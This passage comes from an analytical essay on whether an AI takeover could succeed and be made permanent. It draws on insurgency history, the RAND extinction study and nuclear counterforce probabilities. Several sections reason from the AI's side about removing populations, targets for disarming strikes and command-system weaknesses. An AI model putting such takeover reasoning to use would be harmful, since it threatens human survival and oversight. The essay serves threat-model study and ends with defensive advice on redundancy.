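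Both explanations are about how civilians choose sides, which would matter more to an AI that needed human workers or soldiers than to one that needed nobody. The latter would care mainly about whether bombing got rid of the insurgents, and in Vietnam it seldom did. Of the 289 bombed hamlets that had been under full insurgent control in July, 267 were still under moderate or full insurgent control in December.

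That is evidence of how well scattered fighters can survive. In that comparison, a hamlet counted as bombed after a single mission, but heavier bombing does not seem to have worked any better. Kocher and colleagues estimate that a hamlet under full insurgent control was 11.5 percentage points more likely to stay that way after ten missions in September than after none. But the study counts hamlets rather than people. If bombing drove most inhabitants away, the Viet Cong may sometimes have kept control of a place with few people left to recruit or tax.

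### Making the stronger side leave

When insurgents win, it is usually by making the stronger side suffer rather than by destroying its army. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling points out that the Jews in Palestine in the late 1940s could not expel the British, but could cause enough pain and fear to influence the British decision. He describes the Algerian war against France as a similar contest over which side could endure more suffering. French troops kept trying to turn it into a contest of strength, but failed partly because the insurgents lived among their victims, whom the army could not protect everywhere at once.

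This is coercion of the stronger side by the weaker one. The occupier could stay, but decides that staying costs too much.

Mack explains why powerful countries so often make that decision. For insurgents in a distant colony, already under occupation, the war is total. They cannot invade the occupier's homeland, so for the occupier the war is limited and has to compete with everything else the government and the public want to spend money and lives on. The occupier therefore uses only a small part of its strength. At the height of the Vietnam War, the American troops there were less than 0.25 per cent of the American population.

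The insurgents don't have to win battles as long as they survive and keep the war a burden on their opponent. In Algeria, the French army destroyed the nationalists' network in Algiers, and the nationalists never regained the military initiative. But France had to deploy as many as 400,000 soldiers, and opposition to the war grew at home. Mack thinks this was mainly because of the burden on the French themselves, although the army's use of torture also turned people against the war. France gave up within four years of its victory in Algiers.

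Mack largely takes the insurgents' survival for granted because he is interested in how they win. He does say that guerrillas may protect themselves by hiding among a friendly population or anonymously in a city, or by living in remote mountains and forests with supplies from abroad.

An AI could weaken all of these protections. A friendly population shelters guerrillas only if the occupier is unwilling to kill or move everyone. Anonymity is harder to keep from an opponent that can search millions of hours of camera footage. In a worldwide takeover, there might be no foreign supplier. Remote terrain would still hide people, but it would also keep them far from most of what an AI needs.

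### Would an AI give up?

An AI would have no voters or conscripts, and it might not mind how long a war lasted. That removes much of the pressure that made France and the United States leave, but perhaps not all of it. Mack argues that limited wars cause disputes even in dictatorships, because members of the ruling elite disagree about what the war is worth. Portugal had no free elections, yet its elite was divided over its African wars, and a coup overthrew the government in 1974. Many AIs with different goals might similarly disagree about how many resources to use fighting humans. A single AI with one consistent goal would have no such factions, though it would still care about wasting resources.

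Whether the AI would treat the war as limited depends on how dangerous the survivors were. If they could only damage a few mines, it might decide they were not worth fighting. If they could build a rival AI, its survival would be at stake and it would have reason to use everything it had. The Algerian insurgents had an advantage because they could hurt France badly without threatening its existence. People trying to reverse a takeover would have to threaten the AI's control, which would give it a reason to fight to the end.

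Mack makes an exception for settlers who have taken power for themselves, as in Rhodesia. Their survival is at stake and they face almost no political limits on using force, so he expects them to be more formidable opponents than a much stronger colonial power. An AI with nowhere to withdraw to would resemble them in this respect.

White rule nevertheless ended in Rhodesia in 1980 and in South Africa in 1994, so an opponent with nowhere to go can still concede. But both governments depended on black workers and foreign trade, and they could negotiate terms that let white people stay. An AI might be open to similar pressure if it still needed human workers, but it would be much harder to influence if it needed nobody.

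The AI might also have an option that politics denied to France. Suppose that a region is worth 10 a year to an occupier, while guards and sabotage cost it 12. It loses 2 a year by staying, so it should leave. But suppose that it could instead end the resistance permanently by killing or expelling the whole population, at a single cost of 30. Over ten years it would gain:

10 × 10 − 30 = 70

The numbers are invented, but they show why making an occupation harder may not be enough. If the AI has no moral objection to removing people, the survivors also have to make removal too hard to be worthwhile.

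Schelling thinks that by August 1945 the United States had the economic and technical capacity to exterminate Japan's population even without nuclear weapons. But it had no reason to do so, and he doubts that it could have kept up the will once the anger of war had passed. Defeated peoples have often survived because the victor showed restraint. An AI might not, so the fact that scattered populations have outlasted modern armies is weaker evidence that they could outlast an AI.

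Even a successful insurgency might not reverse a takeover. When France left Algeria, the Algerians got their country back but gained no control over France. If an AI withdrew from a mountain range because saboteurs kept cutting its power lines, the people there would be free, but the AI would still control the rest of the world. To win more than that, they would need to threaten something the AI could not move or replace.

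Machines can also be easier to protect than people. The French could not fence off everyone the Algerian insurgents might attack, but an AI could put its most important computers in a few guarded sites, perhaps on islands or in deserts. Everything that supplied those computers would be harder to protect. Long power lines, pipelines and mines would be the best targets for saboteurs, and human employees could let them inside. An AI would become less vulnerable as it produced more of what it needed inside its guarded sites.

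### How Britain ended the Boer resistance

In the Second Boer War (1899–1902), Britain ended the Boers' guerrilla campaign by cutting the fighters off from their own people. The Boers were the mainly Dutch-descended settlers of two republics in southern Africa. Scholtz writes in *Lessons from the Southern African wars* that British troops had occupied most of the republics' territory by August 1900. But the Boer leaders refused to submit and turned to guerrilla warfare.

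The British burned farms and moved more than 100,000 Boer civilians, mostly women and children, into concentration camps. The history website Brewminate reports that more than 20,000 women and children had died there of starvation and disease by the time the Boers surrendered in May 1902.

*Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (Downes, 2007) uses the Boer War to examine when indiscriminate violence against civilians can defeat guerrillas, although such violence is often said to fail because it drives people to the guerrillas' side. Lyall describes how forced resettlement can deprive insurgents of taxes, supplies and safe places to gather. People who have lost everything may also join the government's army for the pay. Besides frightening people, the British held Boer families in guarded camps, where they could not feed the guerrillas, whereas villagers in Vietnam could stay where they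 were after an air raid and go on feeding the Viet Cong.

Several conditions helped the British. The Boer population was small enough for Britain to intern much of it, and the guerrillas had no foreign power to resupply them. Britain also had a very large army in the country, which could burn farms, guard camps and build lines of small forts to restrict the guerrillas' movements. Bombers could have burned the farms, but they could not have moved the families to camps or held them there.

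The war still ended in submission. Thousands of Boer fighters were in the field when their leaders accepted British rule in return for a promise of eventual self-government. The leaders could see they were losing, and their families were dying in the camps, so both denial and punishment probably influenced the decision. If the Boers had expected the British to kill them all, some might have fought on for much longer.

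An AI could create some of the same conditions without camps, since destroying farms and transport would cut many fighters off from their food. Groups with few supporters can be vulnerable even to an attacker with no army nearby. Pape describes how Al Qaeda, which had little local support in Pakistan after 2001, struggled to replace its losses. Selective American air strikes wore the group down, and a special forces raid killed its leader in 2011.

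That campaign took about a decade and depended on informants and other human sources to find a fairly small number of people. An AI might find them faster with better surveillance, but it would have fewer informants if everyone was its enemy. Small groups that fed themselves in remote places would be especially hard to find, but they would have to spend much of their time getting food, leaving less time to make explosives or travel to a distant power line.

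## How complete would the incapacitation have to be?

A few families who grow their own food in a remote valley might hide from an AI for decades. An AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to find them, but one that only wanted to stay in control could ignore them unless they could threaten it.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three outcomes that people often run together:

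1. Human extinction means that no living member of our species remains.
2. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, though many of them may still be alive.
3. Permanent human disempowerment means that people permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, along with any realistic way of getting it back. They might still be numerous and rich.

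A disaster could wreck the world economy without ending civilisation, and civilisation could end without everyone dying, because people live in many environments and some depend on infrastructure much less than others.

Takeover is closest to disempowerment, but the two aren't quite the same, because people could also lose their influence permanently to a small group of people who controlled the AIs. An AI could also cause extinction without taking over for long, since it would soon break down if it killed everyone before it was self-sufficient.

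Sienicki and Sienicki insist that permanence needs its own evidence. A society that has not recovered after fifty years may still recover later, and two catastrophes that do similar damage can have very different results if only one of them leaves people with the knowledge and organisation to rebuild. They express this with a simple formula:

P(catastrophe and a permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

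Q is the probability that people avoid all three outcomes after a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 per cent and Q were 0.8, the probability of a permanent loss by this route would be 2 per cent. Gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe would add to that. The history of bombing is little help in estimating Q, because West Germany and Japan rebuilt with the victors' permission.

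### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon studied the most demanding of the three outcomes in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer gives their starting hypothesis: nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They tested it against three kinds of threat and reached a different conclusion about each:

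- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive and could eventually rebuild the population.
- **Pandemics.** The team could not rule out extinction. The main obstacle for the AI would be communities that isolated themselves.
- **Changes to the climate.** Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but deliberate heating with much more powerful greenhouse gases could.

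The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* says the RAND report describes deliberate heating as a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of the hypothesis, but adds that an AI's role in causing it is unclear.

The team also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. It would have to have extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
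3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep working without people, because it would still have to deal with the survivors after society had begun to collapse.

Humanity is hard to wipe out because people are so dispersed. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 alive. Even one that killed 99.9999 per cent would leave about 8,000, though they might be too scattered to find each other. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* adds that survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could still follow.

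Takeover requires less than extinction does. An AI would not need to aim for extinction, and if Cotra is right that it could hold power while people still did some of the physical work, it would not need to be able to operate without people either. It would still have to control important physical systems, and it would probably have to hide its plans for a while. The 800,000 survivors of the imaginary disease would be enough for the species to survive, but they might be unable to interfere with the AI.

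### The surrender after Rotterdam

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, objected to the RAND study on similar grounds. It argued that those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. They show their strength and disable enough of their opponents' ability to resist. Its example is the Netherlands in 1940, where the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people and a country of 9 million surrendered:

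1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 = about 0.01 per cent

The Observatory adds that an AI in control could kill everyone later, by any method and as slowly as it liked. RAND's approach leaves out this possibility, which is a serious gap. RAND concludes that extinction is implausible unless somebody intends it, but that conclusion covers only the three threats its report examined. An AI that already controlled the world's land and energy might cause extinction without intending to, by using them for something else.

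Rotterdam, however, is a poor example of disabling an opponent. In *Spare Them the Fate of Warsaw!*, Postma (2019) reconstructs the surrender from Dutch military archives. Germany invaded on 10 May. Its paratroopers landed around The Hague to capture the queen, the cabinet and the high command, but Dutch troops drove them off the airfields the same day. In the east, the German army broke through the main defensive line by 13 May. The defenders fell back to "Fortress Holland", the area around the largest cities, which was protected by rivers and deliberate flooding. The queen and cabinet left for England, and General Henri Winkelman took charge of both the army and the civil government.

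Postma judges that the Dutch position on the morning of 14 May was critical but not hopeless. In Rotterdam, Colonel Pieter Scharroo's troops held the north bank of the river Maas, and he saw no reason to obey an unsigned German ultimatum. While the two sides were still exchanging messages, German aircraft dropped 97 tons of bombs on the city centre. Anne Frank House's *Germany bombs Rotterdam, the Netherlands surrenders* puts the dead at around 850, somewhat fewer than the Observatory does. Scharroo surrendered the city that afternoon. He later explained that he had based his decision on a German threat to bomb Amsterdam, The Hague, Utrecht and Haarlem in the same way.

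Winkelman could still have withdrawn his forces to positions around The Hague and fought on, but the Germans threatened to destroy Utrecht as well. The cabinet had told him to continue the defence without suffering unnecessary losses, and he decided that losing more cities would be unnecessary. His proclamation, reprinted in Osprey Publishing's *The Dutch Surrender to Germany*, ordered the troops to stop fighting "to spare the civil population". *Dutch Capitulation*, a newspaper report of the time, shows that his order did not cover Zeeland, where the fighting continued.

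The Dutch surrender was therefore a case of submission, because Winkelman could still resist and decided not to. The figure of 0.01 per cent measures how many deaths it took to change his mind after the German army had occupied most of the country, not what it would have taken to disable the Dutch army, let alone Dutch society.

Postma and Pape disagree about why Winkelman surrendered. Pape treats the surrender as a success for denial, while Postma thinks the threat to civilians finally decided it. The two explanations fit together fairly well in Pape's formula. Winkelman could delay defeat but hardly expected to prevent it, so the expected benefit of resisting, B × p(B), was already small. Much less punishment was then needed to make the value of resistance negative.

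Rotterdam supports the claim that coercion can take little force when people expect to lose the war but survive the peace. That should worry optimists who rely on human stubbornness. The example is harder to apply to the whole world, because Winkelman could order most of the Dutch forces to stop fighting, and nobody has the authority to surrender for humanity. The Dutch government carried on in London, and Allied armies freed the country by May 1945. An AI would have to deal with the equivalent of those allies before its control was irreversible.

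Germany's defeat is a better example of the Observatory's general point. The Allies left most Germans alive and still made organised resistance impossible, but they needed years of bombing and several huge armies to do it.

### When a single survivor could be too many

An attacker can usually tolerate some survivors. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, attributes the difficulty of a disarming strike to three physical properties: the weapons are small and easy to hide, each can do terrible damage, and missile defences let some through. An attacker has to find and destroy nearly all of them, because even a few survivors could be catastrophic.

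Suppose that an attacker has the same probability, p, of destroying each of n targets, and that the result at one target does not affect the others. The probability of destroying all of them is:

P(all destroyed) = pⁿ

If an attacker has an independent 0.99 probability of destroying each of 100 targets, the probability of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The attacker would destroy 99 targets on average but would more likely than not miss at least one. If the probability for each target is 0.999, the probability of destroying all 100 rises to about 0.90.

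| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 | All of 100 | All of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The attacker's chances improve a lot if it can tolerate a few survivors. With 100 targets and a 0.99 probability of incapacitating each, it has a 92 per cent chance of leaving no more than two. The damage that one or two survivors could do therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the attack.

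### Shared weaknesses

The formula assumes the targets are independent, but real targets often share a command network, a supplier, a software fault or something else. Suppose 100 weapons all receive their orders through one communications system. An attacker has a 0.9 chance of disabling the system, which would make every weapon useless, and a 0.1 chance of achieving nothing.

The attacker's chance of stopping any given weapon is now 0.9, down from 0.99 in the first example, but its chance of stopping all 100 is also 0.9, up from 0.37. If the attacker had to disable each weapon separately, with a 0.9 chance each time, its chance of stopping them all would be about one in 38,000.

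The average number of surviving weapons is ten in both versions, but with the shared system either all of the weapons work or none do. This favours an attacker who needs complete success, though it also makes the attack riskier. Connections can also help the defenders. If an attack on one base alerts the other ninety-nine, the attacker's chance of success against each of them falls.

Nuclear weapons share command and communications systems, and the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that technological change has made these systems especially vulnerable. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn that new military technologies might paralyse or limit retaliation, which could tempt a country to strike first. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay about whether advanced AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, is more sceptical because command systems have many backups. It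 expects an attack on them to suppress decisions for minutes or hours. Even a delay that short would give the attacker more time to find the remaining weapons.

AI could itself become a shared weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures may spread together if essential institutions depend on the same models. If several armies used one AI system to plan operations and pass on orders, and that system sought control, it would not have to defeat them separately.

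### Are nuclear weapons becoming easier to destroy?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that disarming strikes are becoming more feasible. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, describes the three ways countries protect their weapons: putting them in reinforced silos, moving and hiding them, and building many of them.

Better accuracy has weakened the first kind of protection. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a reinforced missile silo. By 2017 the figure was about 90 per cent. Accuracy also makes it easier to aim several warheads at one silo. Planners used to limit themselves to two per silo because of "fratricide", in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next.

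Aiming a third warhead at each silo greatly improves an attacker's chance of destroying them all. If each warhead has a 0.9 chance of destroying its silo and failures are independent, two warheads destroy a silo with probability 0.99 and three with probability 0.999. The chance of destroying all 100 silos in an arsenal rises from 37 to 90 per cent. For 200 silos, the size of a large arsenal in Lieber and Press's summary, it rises from 13 to 82 per cent.

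Press gives lower odds for a land-based American missile. Two of its warheads had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 per cent chance now, not counting a newer fuse. An attacker with a 96 per cent chance against each of 100 silos would have less than a 2 per cent chance of destroying them all.

The second kind of protection, concealment, is weakening as sensors improve. In 1991 the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and uses AI to pick out targets from the data. Lieber and Press also point out that the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War. Cuts in nuclear arsenals have weakened the third kind of protection by leaving fewer weapons to destroy.

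Critics of Lieber and Press mostly accept their argument about silos but question their evidence about hidden weapons. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War data about submarines, so they could show how vulnerable submarines were then but not now. Lieber and Press's analysis of mobile missiles covers North Korea's roads, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the results do not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, argue that Lieber and Press's article gives no technically valid basis for doubting the safety of American missile submarines. They say that assessing the danger would require estimating the greatest distance at which an enemy could hear such a submarine, and that physics limits how far better technology can extend that distance.

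Later writers still disagree about whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that submarines and mobile missiles may become easier to find, and discusses how countries could preserve their ability to retaliate. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, specialists in technology and national security, told 80,000 Hours that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. According to a summary of their interview, an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment in a vast and noisy ocean, and countries with mobile missiles could protect them with decoys, tunnels and movement at night.

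Submarines are the strongest part of the sceptics' case, because an attacker that needs complete success can't make up for one failure with a success elsewhere. Even if it were certain to destroy every silo, bomber and mobile launcher, a 50 per cent chance of finding all the submarines would limit its overall chance of success to 50 per cent. Lieber and Press themselves think that the most powerful countries can still protect their arsenals. Their evidence is more worrying for countries with few weapons and no hard-to-find submarines.

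### Would an AI care about a few surviving weapons?

These studies are about countries, which have cities to lose. But a reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that an AI could restore destroyed copies of itself from backups, so it might accept losing 99 per cent of its side if the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild without opposition. The author agreed that such an AI would be willing to strike with a much smaller military advantage.

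If that is right, the AI would not need a perfect disarming strike. A missile that destroyed one data centre out of a thousand would be an expensive but minor setback. People would also need to know where to aim, and might find that the AI was running on servers in their own cities.

But the backups would be useless without working computers and electricity. People might disrupt both with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, one of the emergency measures that Vermeer examined. If the AI could not repair the damage without human help, a few surviving weapons might be enough to cripple it.

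An AI would also face more opponents than a country planning to attack one rival. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. The AI would have to disable every one that could hurt it, or persuade some of them not to shoot.

### Which survivors would matter?

A submarine crew of about 150 could be more dangerous to an AI than 800,000 farmers. The AI would also have to stop some groups for much longer than others.

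| Survivors | What they might do | How long the AI would have to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Crews of nuclear weapons | Destroy data centres or power grids | From the first minutes until the weapons were gone or its equipment was safe |
| AI researchers with enough chips | Build a rival AI | Until it was too far ahead for a rival to matter |
| People near its power lines and mines | Sabotage its supplies | Until it could guard or replace them |
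| Isolated farming communities | Very little at first, though their descendants might rebuild industry | Possibly centuries |

Survivors are much easier to disable if they depend on each other. Suppose people could stop an AI in any of three ways, and the AI has an independent 0.9 chance of blocking each. It has to block all three, so its chance of success is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. Now suppose there is only one way to stop it, which requires a weapon, knowledge of where its servers are, and communication between the people who have the weapon and those who have the knowledge. The AI has to remove only one of these. If it has an independent 0.9 chance of removing each, the chance that people keep all three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

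Another reason takeover may require much less than extinction is that advanced industry is easier to disable than the species is to wipe out. Any group of survivors large enough to have healthy descendants could continue the species. *Extinction of the human species* similarly notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments in which people live. But a chip factory is useless without electricity, chemicals or trained staff, so an attacker could stop people from building a rival AI while leaving most of them alive.

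### How long would they have to be kept from recovering?

An attacker that leaves people the means to repair what it has destroyed must keep destroying it, as the Allies had to do at Leuna. A takeover is irreversible only if the danger from survivors starts small and declines over time.

If humans have a 10 per cent chance of breaking the AI's control in each decade, their chance of succeeding within a century is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and it keeps rising towards certainty after that. If the initial 10 per cent chance instead halves every decade, the probability that they ever succeed is only about 19 per cent.

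The danger to the AI would probably fade if its economy kept growing while the survivors struggled to feed themselves. If 800,000 people increased by 1 per cent a year, they would need about 250 years to reach 10 million, roughly the population of Britain early in its industrial revolution. By then the AI might be too strong for a new industrial society to threaten. It would also have plenty of time to notice factories and power stations being built.

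The survivors would be much better off if the AI stopped growing, or if they kept modern knowledge and equipment. A country that lost its government but kept its engineers and factories might recover within a few years. The AI would have to disable such a country more thoroughly than it would a scattered population of farmers, or occupy it.

### Diversity and dispersal

Dispersal protects people against an attacker that has to reach every place separately, but much less if the places all rely on the same thing. A thousand towns on one grid can lose power together, and even if each had its own generators, they could all run out of fuel at the same time.

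Diversity deals with this problem more directly. Suppose the nine nuclear-armed countries all used the same command software, and an AI had a 90 per cent chance of disabling it everywhere. If they used nine unrelated systems instead, and the AI had an independent 90 per cent chance against each, its chance of disabling all nine would fall to 39 per cent. Adding nine more bases that ran the original software would leave the chance at 90 per cent.

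It is hard to know how unrelated such systems are. Two countries might write their own software but buy the same chips, or use the same AI model to check the code for faults. Having many separate nuclear command systems also creates more opportunities for accidents and unauthorised launches. Keeping spare transformers, paper manuals and independent radio links in many places is much less dangerous. It would be worth paying for even if an AI never attacks, because it would also help people recover from storms and ordinary wars.
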